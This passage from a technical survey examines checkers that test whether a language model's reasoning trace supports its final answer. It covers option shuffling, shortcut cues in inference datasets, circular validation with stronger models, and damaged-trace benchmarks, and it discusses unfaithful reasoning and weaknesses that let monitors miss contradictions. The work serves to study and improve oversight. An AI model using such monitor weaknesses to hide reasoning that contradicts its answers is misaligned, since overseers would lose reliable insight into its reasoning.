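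$$\text{OSCR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[M(x_d, q_d, t_d) = M(x_d, S(q_d), t_d)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of test questions, and $M$ is the policy's answer given the image or video $x_d$, the question $q_d$ and the trace $t_d$. $S$ shuffles the options, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers are the same option and 0 otherwise. The method reverses the design of the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, who changed the trace and kept the question.

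Suppose that shuffling moves the kangaroo's circle-and-square option from B to D and the triangle-and-square option from C to A. If the policy now follows its trace, it will answer A, a different option from the one it chose before, so the test flags the response. If it relies on the picture instead, it will answer D, the same option as before, and the response passes even though the trace still contradicts the answer. Option shuffling therefore misses contradictions when the policy consistently reaches the same answer without using the trace.

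Shuffling the answer options also produces false alarms. Models trained on written-out reasoning often end a trace with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, C refers to a different option, so a model that keeps choosing C changes its answer even though its original trace and answer agreed. Huang and colleagues use this to explain the low rates of a model trained on written-out reasoning but not yet with GRPO. On three video question benchmarks, only 5.9% (TempCompass), 12.5% (VideoMME) and 31.4% (MMVU) of its answers stayed the same after shuffling. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so rates below that suggest the model was systematically following the letters.

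On MMVU, this model's consistency rate, as measured by GPT-4o-mini, fell by less than three points during GRPO training, while the share of answers that survived shuffling rose from 31.4% to 49.8%. Consistency therefore got slightly worse by the first measure but much better by the second. The most likely explanation is that shuffling mainly measures how much the policy's answers depend on option letters, and that dependence can weaken while contradictions become more common.

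The second run takes fairly little compute, because the policy generates only an answer and no new trace. When Huang and colleagues used shuffling as part of a training reward, total training time rose 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours. They expect that reusing computations from the first run would reduce the added time. The test doesn't need a separate checker, but it needs access to the policy and a list of options to shuffle. Huang and colleagues propose having a language model reword the question instead, which might extend the method to questions without options.

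*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also needs access to the model that wrote the response, but it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It combines the model's internal activations with a larger model's labels for each reasoning step. The labels reflect whether the step has support in the supplied context, fits the earlier steps and helps to justify the conclusion. The estimate can warn users about doubtful answers, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning and answer are consistent. The kangaroo response has the right answer, so *ChainUQ* should give it high confidence, while a consistency checker should flag it.

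## Shortcuts in natural language inference, and whether consistency checkers share them

Cao and colleagues modelled their consistency classifier on natural language inference. On the standard datasets for that task, a model can often predict the label without comparing the premise with the hypothesis, a well-documented weakness. A consistency checker with the same weakness could do well on a test set without comparing the trace with the answer.

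### Cues in inference data

The weakness comes from how researchers collected the data. For SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, crowd workers read an image caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses about it: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later corpus with premises from many genres, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label.

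The classifier could do this because the workers wrote each type of hypothesis in habitual ways. To contradict a caption, they often used a negation such as "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For a true hypothesis, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For a hypothesis that might be true, they added a detail or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example paired a caption about two dogs running through a field with "There are animals outdoors" and with a sentence about puppies running to catch a stick.

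Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. They looked for words that give the label away. For a word $w$ and a label $l$, they computed

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\operatorname{count}(w, l)}{\operatorname{count}(w)}$$

which is close to 1 if nearly every hypothesis containing the word has that label. The largest gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. The other eight datasets paired or converted existing sentences, and on four of them the hypothesis alone was no help at all. But on one of the eight, a hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published result from a model that used both texts was 80.6%.

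A shortcut can be defined more generally. Let $x$ be the whole input, $y$ the correct label and $\varphi(x)$ a part of the input, or a simple feature of it, that leaves out something the task requires. The data contain a shortcut if some rule $f$ that uses only $\varphi(x)$ beats the most common label:

$$\max_f P\left[f(\varphi(x)) = y\right] > \max_l P\left[y = l\right]$$

This is a property of the data, so to find out whether a particular model uses the shortcut, researchers test it on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) did this with phrases that strongly predict a label in SNLI. For instance, 85.2% of the hypotheses that mention "video games" are contradictions. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model further trained on SNLI, scored 98.9% when such phrases pointed to the right label and 75.8% when they pointed to the wrong one. A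 model that relied only on the phrases would have scored zero on the second group, so RoBERTa must have used the premise too, but the cues still misled it on some examples. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) isolated the effect of the hypothesis by giving RoBERTa premises with no useful information. It measured a bias of 23.3 percentage points towards what the hypothesis alone suggested, and RoBERTa did worse than chance on hypotheses without helpful cues.

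Some shortcuts use both texts but ignore how the words fit together. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models accept such pairs because of word overlap. They tested three versions of this shortcut, in which a premise entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete clause or phrase within it. The last version fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail that the artist slept. MultiNLI's training data does little to discourage the shortcut, since word overlap gives the right label in 2,158 examples and the wrong one in only 261.

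McCoy and colleagues generated HANS, a set of 30,000 test pairs, from templates. Half of the pairs fit the overlap rules and half break them. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, got nearly all of the first half right but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A consistency checker could make the same mistake by passing any answer whose words occur in the trace. The kangaroo trace mentions the circle, the square and the triangle, so it contains the key words of both option B and option C.

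### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to delete the examples that contain cues, but this can create new ones. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Liu and colleagues tried deleting training examples with give-away phrases. For ESIM, an older inference model, one version of this filter narrowed the gap between easy and hard examples from 29 to 19 points, mostly because accuracy on the easy ones fell from 97.6% to 88.2%. Accuracy on the hard ones rose only from 68.2% to 68.8%. The filter had discarded more than half of the training data, and training on a random sample the size of the filtered set gave 64.2% on the hard examples. Filtering therefore helped, but most of the benefit only offset the loss of data.

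A filter can also remove a cue from one part of a dataset and leave it in another. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule based only on hypothesis length. Filtering cut the rule's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 51.0% to 39.0% on the normal set. On the set meant to be hard, the rule scored 54.0%, which the paper attributes to a surplus of entailments there.

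Another approach keeps all the examples but gives less weight to those that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives example $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{c_i^{\lambda} + \varepsilon}$$

where $c_i$ is the hypothesis-only model's confidence, $\lambda$ is 1.5 and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With these weights, a small model's accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and its agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%.

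This agreement figure is hard to interpret without the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. Only the lower figure is possible if all the models were tested on the same examples. Two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the same examples must both be right on at least 46.8% of them, which is more than the reported agreement. At 45.8%, the reweighted model agrees with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect model would, so by this measure almost nothing is left to fix. However, the hypothesis-only models of 2018 scored 67% to 69% on SNLI, so Mathew's probably missed many of the cues. The reweighted model also failed tests of negation and numbers.

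Adversarial data collection has held up better. For ANLI, annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, so a hypothesis with an obvious cue was less likely to enter the dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, compared it with MultiNLI by deleting every noun from the test items. Most of these items should then be difficult or impossible to judge, so a model that still does well must be getting help from the words that remain. They calculated the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

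$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are its accuracy before and after the deletion, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Seven large language models that answered without first reasoning retained 36% to 70% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. OLMo 3 retained 68% on MultiNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

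All these remedies need either a cue that someone has already found or a model that can find one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that methods for examining a model's internal workings could one day identify shortcuts without a person guessing them first, and remove them directly from the model.

### When the hypothesis is already familiar

Large language models also use a different cue, their prior knowledge. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on whether one short statement entailed another. The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the premise should almost never entail the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush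 resided in Texas" does not. In a separate prompt, each model labelled the hypothesis as true, false or unknown. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly report an entailment when they had labelled the hypothesis true.

Names appear to trigger this knowledge. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the people and places in the original pairs with other well-known ones, which left the correct labels unchanged, GPT-3.5 found only 55% of the entailments, down from 92%. They also compared pairs where judging only whether the hypothesis is true gives the right label with pairs where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. Instructions to ignore prior knowledge had little effect.

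*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) found that this bias does harm only when the premise is unfamiliar to the model, and used this finding to build a prompting method that reduced the bias. The models in the 2023 study are now several generations old, and newer ones may be less prone to the error. But the same error would be serious in a consistency checker, because a checker that recognises the correct answer might pass it whatever the trace concludes. It would then miss the cases in which an outcome reward rewards an answer that the reasoning contradicts.

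### From inference models to consistency checkers

The argument that consistency checkers share these problems assumes that checking consistency is the same kind of task as natural language inference, that the checker's data contains cues, and that the checker uses them. If all three hold, the checker should fail when the cues change. Reinforcement learning could change them, because it changes the text that the checker reads.

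The similarity between the tasks is clearest for Cao and colleagues' classifier, which is an inference model. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, also applied entailment models to reasoning. They trained one to judge whether a passage of several sentences supports a claim. They then used it to discard a model's attempts in which the reasoning did not support the answer, and took a vote among the rest. This raised accuracy by 6% on average across three multiple-choice datasets.

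However, a checker that extracts a conclusion has a simpler task. If a trace ends with "so the trailer is closer", the checker only has to find that statement and compare it with the answer. It doesn't have to work out what the reasoning implies, and the cues that predict entailment in SNLI have no obvious role. This is a good reason to expect checkers to use fewer shortcuts when they look for contradictions between a stated conclusion and an answer. It is a weaker reason when they look for non-support, or when they check traces in which the model rejects an option early and endorses it at the end.

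It is also less clear that the checker's data contain cues. The SNLI workers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis, whereas a policy writes its trace and answer before anyone labels them. That makes consistency data more like the datasets on which Poliak and colleagues found smaller gains or none. Models also leave cues when they write to a given label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as the SNLI workers. Classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on SNLI. To contradict captions, GPT-4 wrote more than 10,000 times that someone was "swimming in a pool". But these models knew the label in advance, as the SNLI workers did, so the result applies mainly to synthetic test sets, in which a model writes mismatches on request.

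Cues can also enter consistency data when some models produce far more mismatches than others. After standard training, the four models that Cao and colleagues studied had inconsistency rates of 100%, 30.2%, 32.7% and 16.3% on PuzzleVQA. On a test set with equal numbers of responses from each model, a rule that flagged everything in the first model's writing style and passed everything else would agree with the labels 80% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "consistent". Cao and colleagues do not mention balancing their classifier's data by model. Style could explain part of the classifier's 97.3% accuracy on puzzles, but not all of it.

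Whether the answer is right can be a cue too. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B after standard training, Cao and colleagues sorted the responses on MathVision, a visual mathematics benchmark, as follows:

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 9.08% | 1.48% |
| Wrong answer | 30.20% | 59.24% |

Consider a rule that calls every wrong answer inconsistent and every right answer consistent, without reading the trace. It agrees with the labels in the top left and bottom right cells:

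$$9.08\% + 59.24\% = 68.3\%$$

This beats the 60.7% from calling every pair inconsistent. The rule has 98% recall on mismatches, but it also wrongly flags 77% of the consistent pairs.

The rule stops working when the data change. After Cao and colleagues trained the same model with a consistency reward, the rule agreed with only 45.2% of the MathVision labels, whereas calling every response consistent would have agreed with 69.2%. On PuzzleVQA, even before that training, the rule agreed with 66.2% of the labels, whereas always choosing the most common label would have agreed with 83.5%. A checker that had learned to rely on correctness from the first set of MathVision responses would therefore have done worse than a coin toss on those produced after training.

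Cao and colleagues' classifier probably could not follow this rule closely, because it has neither the answer key nor the image. A large language model could come closer by solving the problems that can be solved from the text alone. Either could more easily use a missing conclusion as a cue. By the earlier estimate, about 53% of these MathVision responses had no extractable conclusion, and only about 7% contradicted themselves. If that estimate is right, a rule that flagged only missing conclusions would match about 93% of the labels but miss every contradiction.

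### Do checkers use the cues?

RoBERTa learned that "nobody" signals a contradiction because its training on SNLI rewarded that association. The main objection to applying the inference results to prompted checkers is that a general-purpose model asked whether a trace matches an answer has had no such training on consistency data.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis provide the best evidence against this objection. They prompted their language models without training them on the task, and most still did much better on MultiNLI than on ANLI when the nouns were removed. The models might have memorised MultiNLI from the web, so one of the paper's checks for this used OLMo 3, whose training data is public. A search of an earlier version of that data found 71% to 72% of the premises from the first two rounds of ANLI but only 21% of those from MultiNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation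 explained the gap. Across 80 comparisons, items whose premises the search had found were no more robust than the others.

They then built 368 new items from text published after September 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MultiNLI and some under instructions to avoid its known cues. When the researchers deleted nouns, all eight models tested retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the items written to avoid the cues. When they instead deleted function words, such as "not" and "some", which carry many of the cues, the models retained more on the items written to avoid them. Language models can evidently pick up these associations without being trained on the labels.

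However, deleting the nouns shows what a model can do with only the remaining words, and it may rely on those words much less when it has the full text. Models that reason before answering may also differ. Grok 4.7, the only such model in the study, retained 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI. This gap is much smaller than those of the other models, but the comparison used only 400 items from each task.

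Extraction is less exposed to this problem because the checker returns an option rather than choosing between "consistent" and "inconsistent". The checker could still solve the question itself instead of extracting the answer from the reasoning, which would hide a mismatch whenever the final answer was right. Lin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter checker detected 94% of the inconsistencies that DeepSeek-V3 found, so it cannot have made this error often unless both models made it on the same responses.

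More direct evidence comes from reward models that score reasoning for correctness. Such a model takes a question and a solution and estimates the chance that the solution is right. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed or changed parts of the input and measured how the scores changed. Deleting the question had the least effect, and a reward model still ranked the candidate solutions in much the same order. The researchers also had a reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, this raised accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question and to 66.1% without it.

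Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it answers the question. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, because choosing among 16 solutions gained only about two points to begin with. Deleting the first half of every solution still left accuracy at 65.5%. A solution also tends to repeat the numbers and conditions it needs, so deleting the question may remove little information. The models did react to conflicts between question and solution, since pairing a solution with the wrong question or changing the question's numbers moved the scores more than deleting the question did.

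A consistency checker also needs the question less than any other part of the input, since its job is to compare the reasoning with the answer. Deleting the reasoning and keeping the answer would be a better analogy, and this deletion changed the scores more than any other that Xu and colleagues tried. Their reward models therefore used the reasoning, although the experiment does not show whether they checked that it led to the answer.

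An ordinary inference model does poorly when researchers apply it to reasoning traces without further training. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used a version of RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI to judge whether the question and the earlier steps entailed each new step. They compared the results with labels from FaithCoT-Bench, a set of traces that people marked as faithful or unfaithful. On 633 traces, several simple signals separated the two groups as follows:

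| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average entailment score of the steps | 0.493 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 |
| Total number of steps | 0.575 |
| Whether the final answer is wrong | 0.696 |

The average entailment score was no better than guessing. The number of unsupported steps did slightly better, but a longer trace has more steps that can fail, and counting all the steps worked just as well. When Angdembay and colleagues used the share of unsupported steps instead, the signal fell to chance among right answers and among wrong answers, so the inference model's count had mostly measured the length of the trace.

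A wrong answer predicted unfaithfulness better than any of the automatic metrics did, and only a prompted language model was a better predictor. In this benchmark, 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in a wrong answer, so correctness is a cue, as it is on MathVision. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have known which answers were right, in which case part of the association comes from the labelling.

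These results don't rule out a good entailment-based consistency checker, because the labels mark unfaithfulness rather than mismatches between reasoning and answer, and MultiNLI contains short passages rather than chains of calculations. Sanyal and colleagues found a similar problem with transfer. In samples of 100 items, a RoBERTa model trained on inference data scored higher than GPT-4 on two inference datasets, but on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions, it scored 0.41 and GPT-4 scored 0.68. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by training on actual traces and answers, but their classifier may have learned whatever cues those traces contain.

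### Partial-input tests for a consistency checker

The way to find out is to hide or change part of the input and see whether the verdict responds as it should. Several such tests would suit a consistency checker:

| Test | Input | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The question and answer without the trace | Verdicts still predict the labels better than the most common label does |
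| Trace only | The question and trace without the answer | Verdicts still predict the labels better than the most common label does |
| Last sentence only | The answer and the last sentence of the trace | Verdicts on support barely change, although the argument is gone |
| Swapped pairs | A trace with the answer from another response | The checker passes answers that the trace does not reach |
| One-word edit | A trace with one word changed so that its conclusion flips | The verdict stays the same |

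Researchers can run the answer-only and trace-only tests in two ways. They can train a new classifier on the partial input, as Gururangan and colleagues did, to see whether the data contain a cue. They can also give the partial input to a finished checker, as Xu and colleagues did with reward models, to see whether its output depends on the missing part. Any checker trained on data with a cue might rely on it, but finding the cue doesn't prove that a particular checker does.

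The second method needs care because a checker may default to one answer when text is missing. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of MultiNLI items. It retained only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after they corrected for this preference. A consistency checker that flags almost everything when the trace is missing might likewise seem to have no shortcut, even if its scores still separate the two classes. AUROC avoids this problem.

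How to interpret the last-sentence test depends on the checker's purpose. A checker that only has to detect a contradiction between the stated conclusion and the answer can often rely on the last sentence, and doing so is no fault. But if it is supposed to judge whether the reasoning supports the answer, its verdict should also depend on the argument. The legal response about the burnt equipment, whose last line goes against its analysis, would show whether a checker takes the argument into account.

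Swapped pairs are most informative when both responses answer the same question. An answer from a different question would often be easy to reject because it has the wrong form or concerns the wrong subject. Take two responses whose traces $t_1$ and $t_2$ reach different conclusions, each matching its own answer, $a_1$ or $a_2$. They can be combined in four ways:

| | Answer $a_1$ | Answer $a_2$ |
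|---|---|---|
| Trace $t_1$ | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Trace $t_2$ | Inconsistent | Consistent |

A rule that uses only the trace must give both pairs in a row the same verdict, so it is right exactly half the time. A rule that uses only the answer is also right half the time, because it must give both pairs in a column the same verdict. Writing style, trace length and the correctness of the answer are therefore useless on this test, and a checker can beat 50% only by using both the trace and the answer. The groups of responses that GRPO samples are suitable for building the test because responses within a group often disagree. Someone would still have to confirm that each original pair is consistent.

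A checker that relies on word overlap could still score well on this test if each trace mentions only the answer it reaches. Overlap is less useful when traces discuss several options, like the one about the kangaroo. One-word edits test more directly whether a checker relies on it. In the traffic cone example, changing "trailer" to "cone" in the trace's conclusion should change the verdict from inconsistent to consistent, though almost all the words stay the same. The edit works best on a short trace, because in a longer one the earlier reasoning would still favour the trailer, and a checker that reads the whole argument could reasonably still flag it.

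Lin and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues all report their checkers' accuracy only on complete inputs. Huang and colleagues' option shuffling tests the policy, not the checker. Deleting the trace from the input to Lin and colleagues' checker and counting how often it still returns the correct option would measure the risk that the checker solves the question itself. Cao and colleagues could test their classifier just as easily by rerunning it on its 18,087 held-out pairs with the traces removed.

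## Testing a checker against human and constructed labels

Partial-input tests can show that a checker ignores the trace, but a checker that uses the whole input can still reach the wrong verdict. To measure how often this happens, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that they treat as the truth. Human labels show whether the checker agrees with people on real responses, but they are slow to collect and people disagree with one another. A stronger model can label thousands of responses cheaply, but agreement with those labels shows only that the checker matches that model. Researchers can also introduce faults into good traces. Because they know where each fault is, they can measure which ones the checker catches, although real faults may look different.

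### Human labels

Lin and colleagues asked one graduate, proficient in Chinese and English, to judge whether the reasoning trace matched the answer in 100 legal and 100 medical responses from a model after standard training. The correlation between his judgements and DeepSeek-V3's averaged 0.610 across the two subjects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Lin and colleagues conclude that language models can detect inconsistencies effectively. The correlation is statistically significant, but this shows only that the two sets of judgements are related.

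A correlation of 0.61 allows considerable disagreement. Suppose the graduate and DeepSeek-V3 both gave yes-or-no verdicts and each flagged 31 of 100 responses, roughly the rate on legal questions after training. At that correlation, they would both flag about 23 responses, and each would flag about 8 that the other passed. They would agree on about 83% of the responses, but DeepSeek-V3 would miss more than a quarter of the mismatches the graduate found. With only one annotator, we cannot tell whether such disagreements are the model's errors, the graduate's errors or unclear cases.

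Lin and colleagues report no such comparison between a person and the Qwen model that supplied the training reward, so the model's 94% detection rate depends on how good DeepSeek-V3's labels are.

Huang and colleagues compared only overall consistency rates, such as GPT-4o-mini's 81.3% on MathVista after GRPO training and the human experts' 82% on a sample of 50, which don't show how often the checker and the experts agreed on individual responses. If a person and a checker each flag 9 of the same 50 responses as inconsistent, both rates are 82%, but the two could agree on every response or disagree on as many as 18. The comparison is looser still because GPT-4o-mini's rate covers the whole benchmark and the experts' rate covers only the sample. With 50 responses, an observed rate of 82% is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 90%.

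This kind of cancellation occurred in Young's study of whether traces acknowledge a hint. For one type of hint, a phrase search backed by a panel of language models rated 80.6% of traces faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 77.7% faithful. The rates differ by 2.9 points, but the two classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces, or 19%. The panel method alone rated 313 of these faithful and Sonnet alone rated the other 230 faithful, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the averages.

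A common measure of agreement on individual cases is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each kept its overall rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the example with 50 responses, it is 1 if the judges flag the same nine and −0.22 if the two sets of nine don't overlap. For the hints in Young's study that produced nearly equal rates, kappa is only 0.42.

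Larger sets of human labels exist for unfaithful reasoning, such as FaithCoT-Bench, but a checker can judge faithfulness badly and consistency well.

### A stronger model's labels

Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to label their classifier's data. They then trained models with the classifier's reward and used GPT-5 again to measure inconsistency in those models. They did not compare GPT-5's labels with human ones.

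This makes the validation circular. Suppose GPT-5 tends to pass traces that state the final answer without supporting it. The classifier learns to pass them too, the policy is rewarded for writing them, and GPT-5 counts them as consistent. The measured inconsistency rate falls, although a person might see no improvement. Testing the classifier on held-out pairs would not reveal the problem, because GPT-5 labelled those pairs as well.

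Comparing the trained model with a baseline does not fully solve the problem either. Training rewards responses that the classifier passes, so it can increase the share of responses on which the classifier and GPT-5 make the same mistake. The comparison would cancel out much of the effect of GPT-5's errors if those errors were the same on both models' responses.

One of the paper's comparisons suggests that shared errors do not fully explain the classifier's benefit. On CVBench, a visual perception benchmark, GPT-5 found inconsistencies in 8.1% of responses after standard training and 7.4% after training with the classifier. When Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward instead, the rate was 6.0%. If most of the classifier's benefit came from imitating GPT-5's mistakes, we would expect a lower rate with the classifier than with GPT-4o-mini. But the comparison covers only one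 model and one benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini may share some of GPT-5's errors because both come from the same developer.

The measurements by Lin and colleagues are less circular because the reward came from a Qwen model that they had not trained on labels from DeepSeek-V3, the model that measured the result. The two models can still make the same mistakes.

### Deliberately damaged traces

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) built a benchmark from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. They kept 450 solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. They then damaged each solution in two ways, by altering one step and by deleting several, and asked three models from 2025 to judge the results.

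Neither kind of damage changes the trace's conclusion, so a checker that only compares that conclusion with the answer should pass all of these traces. The benchmark tests the harder task of judging whether the reasoning supports the answer.

A language model rewrote one step so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. The rewrite might reverse a comparison, swap two quantities, add an unjustified assumption or misapply a rule. The altered step was always between 30% and 90% of the way through the solution, so a judge could not succeed by inspecting only the beginning or end.

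In one task, the judge read the earlier steps and decided whether the next one followed. In another, it read the whole trace and named the first step that did not follow, or reported that all of them did. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the undamaged solutions to measure false alarms:

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: altered steps caught | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
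| Single step: correct steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole trace: damaged traces flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole trace: altered step named exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole trace: undamaged traces flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

On single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most alterations but also flagged nearly three times as many correct steps as o4-mini. Ranking by detection rate alone would put DeepSeek-V3.1 first, although o4-mini was better at separating good steps from bad ones.

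On whole traces, the judges detected damage 26 to 33 percentage points more often than they located it correctly. Many of the wrong locations were close. The judges named a step within two places of the right one in 76% to 81% of the damaged traces they flagged. All three judges tended to name a step that came too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious.

The false alarms on whole traces are a more serious problem. Even o4-mini flagged two in five undamaged solutions, so some of its flags on damaged traces were probably correct only by chance. Long traces give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If o4-mini had judged 13 steps independently and wrongly flagged each with a probability of 10.4%, it would have flagged 76% of undamaged traces. The actual figure is lower, so it must have judged steps more leniently when it read them together. Some false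 alarms may also occur because the listed inputs for both tasks contain the steps but not the problem, so a correct step that uses a condition from the problem could look unsupported.

For o4-mini, Mittal and Arike break down the single-step results by how much the alteration changed the text:

| Alteration | Example or text similarity | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed | "5! = 120" becomes "4! = 24" | 130 | 93.1% |
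| Operator changed | "add 19x" becomes "subtract 19x" | 117 | 94.9% |
| Minor rewrite | 0.8 to 0.9 | 161 | 91.3% |
| Moderate rewrite | 0.5 to 0.8 | 37 | 81.1% |
| Major rewrite | Below 0.5 | 5 | 100% |

A judge has to follow the argument to catch the error in the first example, because "4! = 24" is true but is not what the solution needs at that point. Moderate rewrites appear to be the hardest to detect, but that figure is based on seven misses in 37 cases, and the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 91%. The steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols on average than those it missed. This suggests that detection rates from mathematics may be too optimistic for legal or medical reasoning, which is mostly prose.

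Constructed labels can also be wrong. If a rewritten step happens to follow from the earlier ones, a judge that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. As evidence that most alterations worked, Mittal and Arike note that all three judges caught 79.8% of them. They also suggest that combining judges could raise detection above 98%. But if a flag from any one judge were enough, the combination would wrongly flag at least 29.6% of correct steps, the share that DeepSeek-V3.1 flags by itself.

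For the second kind of damage, they deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps. The judges rated how much of the necessary reasoning remained, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). GPT-4.1 produced reference scores under the same rules but with access to the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. The average scores were:

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
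|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three judges overrated the damaged traces at every level of deletion. At the highest level, they gave 57% to 75% of traces a 3 or 4, where a 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present. Deletion leaves the beginning and end in place, so this level removes 6 of the 13 steps in a median solution. The judges were also poor at ranking traces by completeness. Their rank correlation with the reference never exceeded 0.33, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was about zero when only 10% of the middle steps were missing.

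How far the judges overrated the traces depends on the reference scores, which also came from a model, GPT-4.1. It produced them with information about what was missing and may have been too strict, since a competent reader can often fill in a deleted step. Mittal and Arike argue that supplying the reference gave GPT-4.1 little advantage as a judge, because o4-mini's average scores were closer to the reference than GPT-4.1's at every level. This addresses whether the reference favoured one judge, but human scores would be needed to settle whether it was too strict.

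Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, also found that models have trouble recognising incomplete reasoning. They asked ten models to write explanations that were sound, deliberately flawed or deliberately incomplete, and then to judge their own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.66 at recognising right answers with sound explanations, 0.58 with flawed explanations and −0.08 with incomplete ones. A low score could mean that a model failed to recognise the gap or that it never left one, so test cases written by the models themselves are weaker evidence than explanations with deletions at known places.

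### When reasonable classifiers disagree

Labels also depend on the judge's criterion, which is why Young's three classifiers gave hint-acknowledgment rates from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same traces. Acknowledging a hint is related to answer consistency but separate from it, because a trace can omit a hint's influence and still lead to the model's answer.

The two classifiers differed most on Qwen3.5-27B. The phrase search with the panel rated 98.9% of that model's traces faithful, and Sonnet rated 68.3% faithful, a gap of 30.6 points. For Seed-1.6-Flash, the gap was only 2.6 points. The classifiers' rankings of the twelve models had a correlation of 0.67, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

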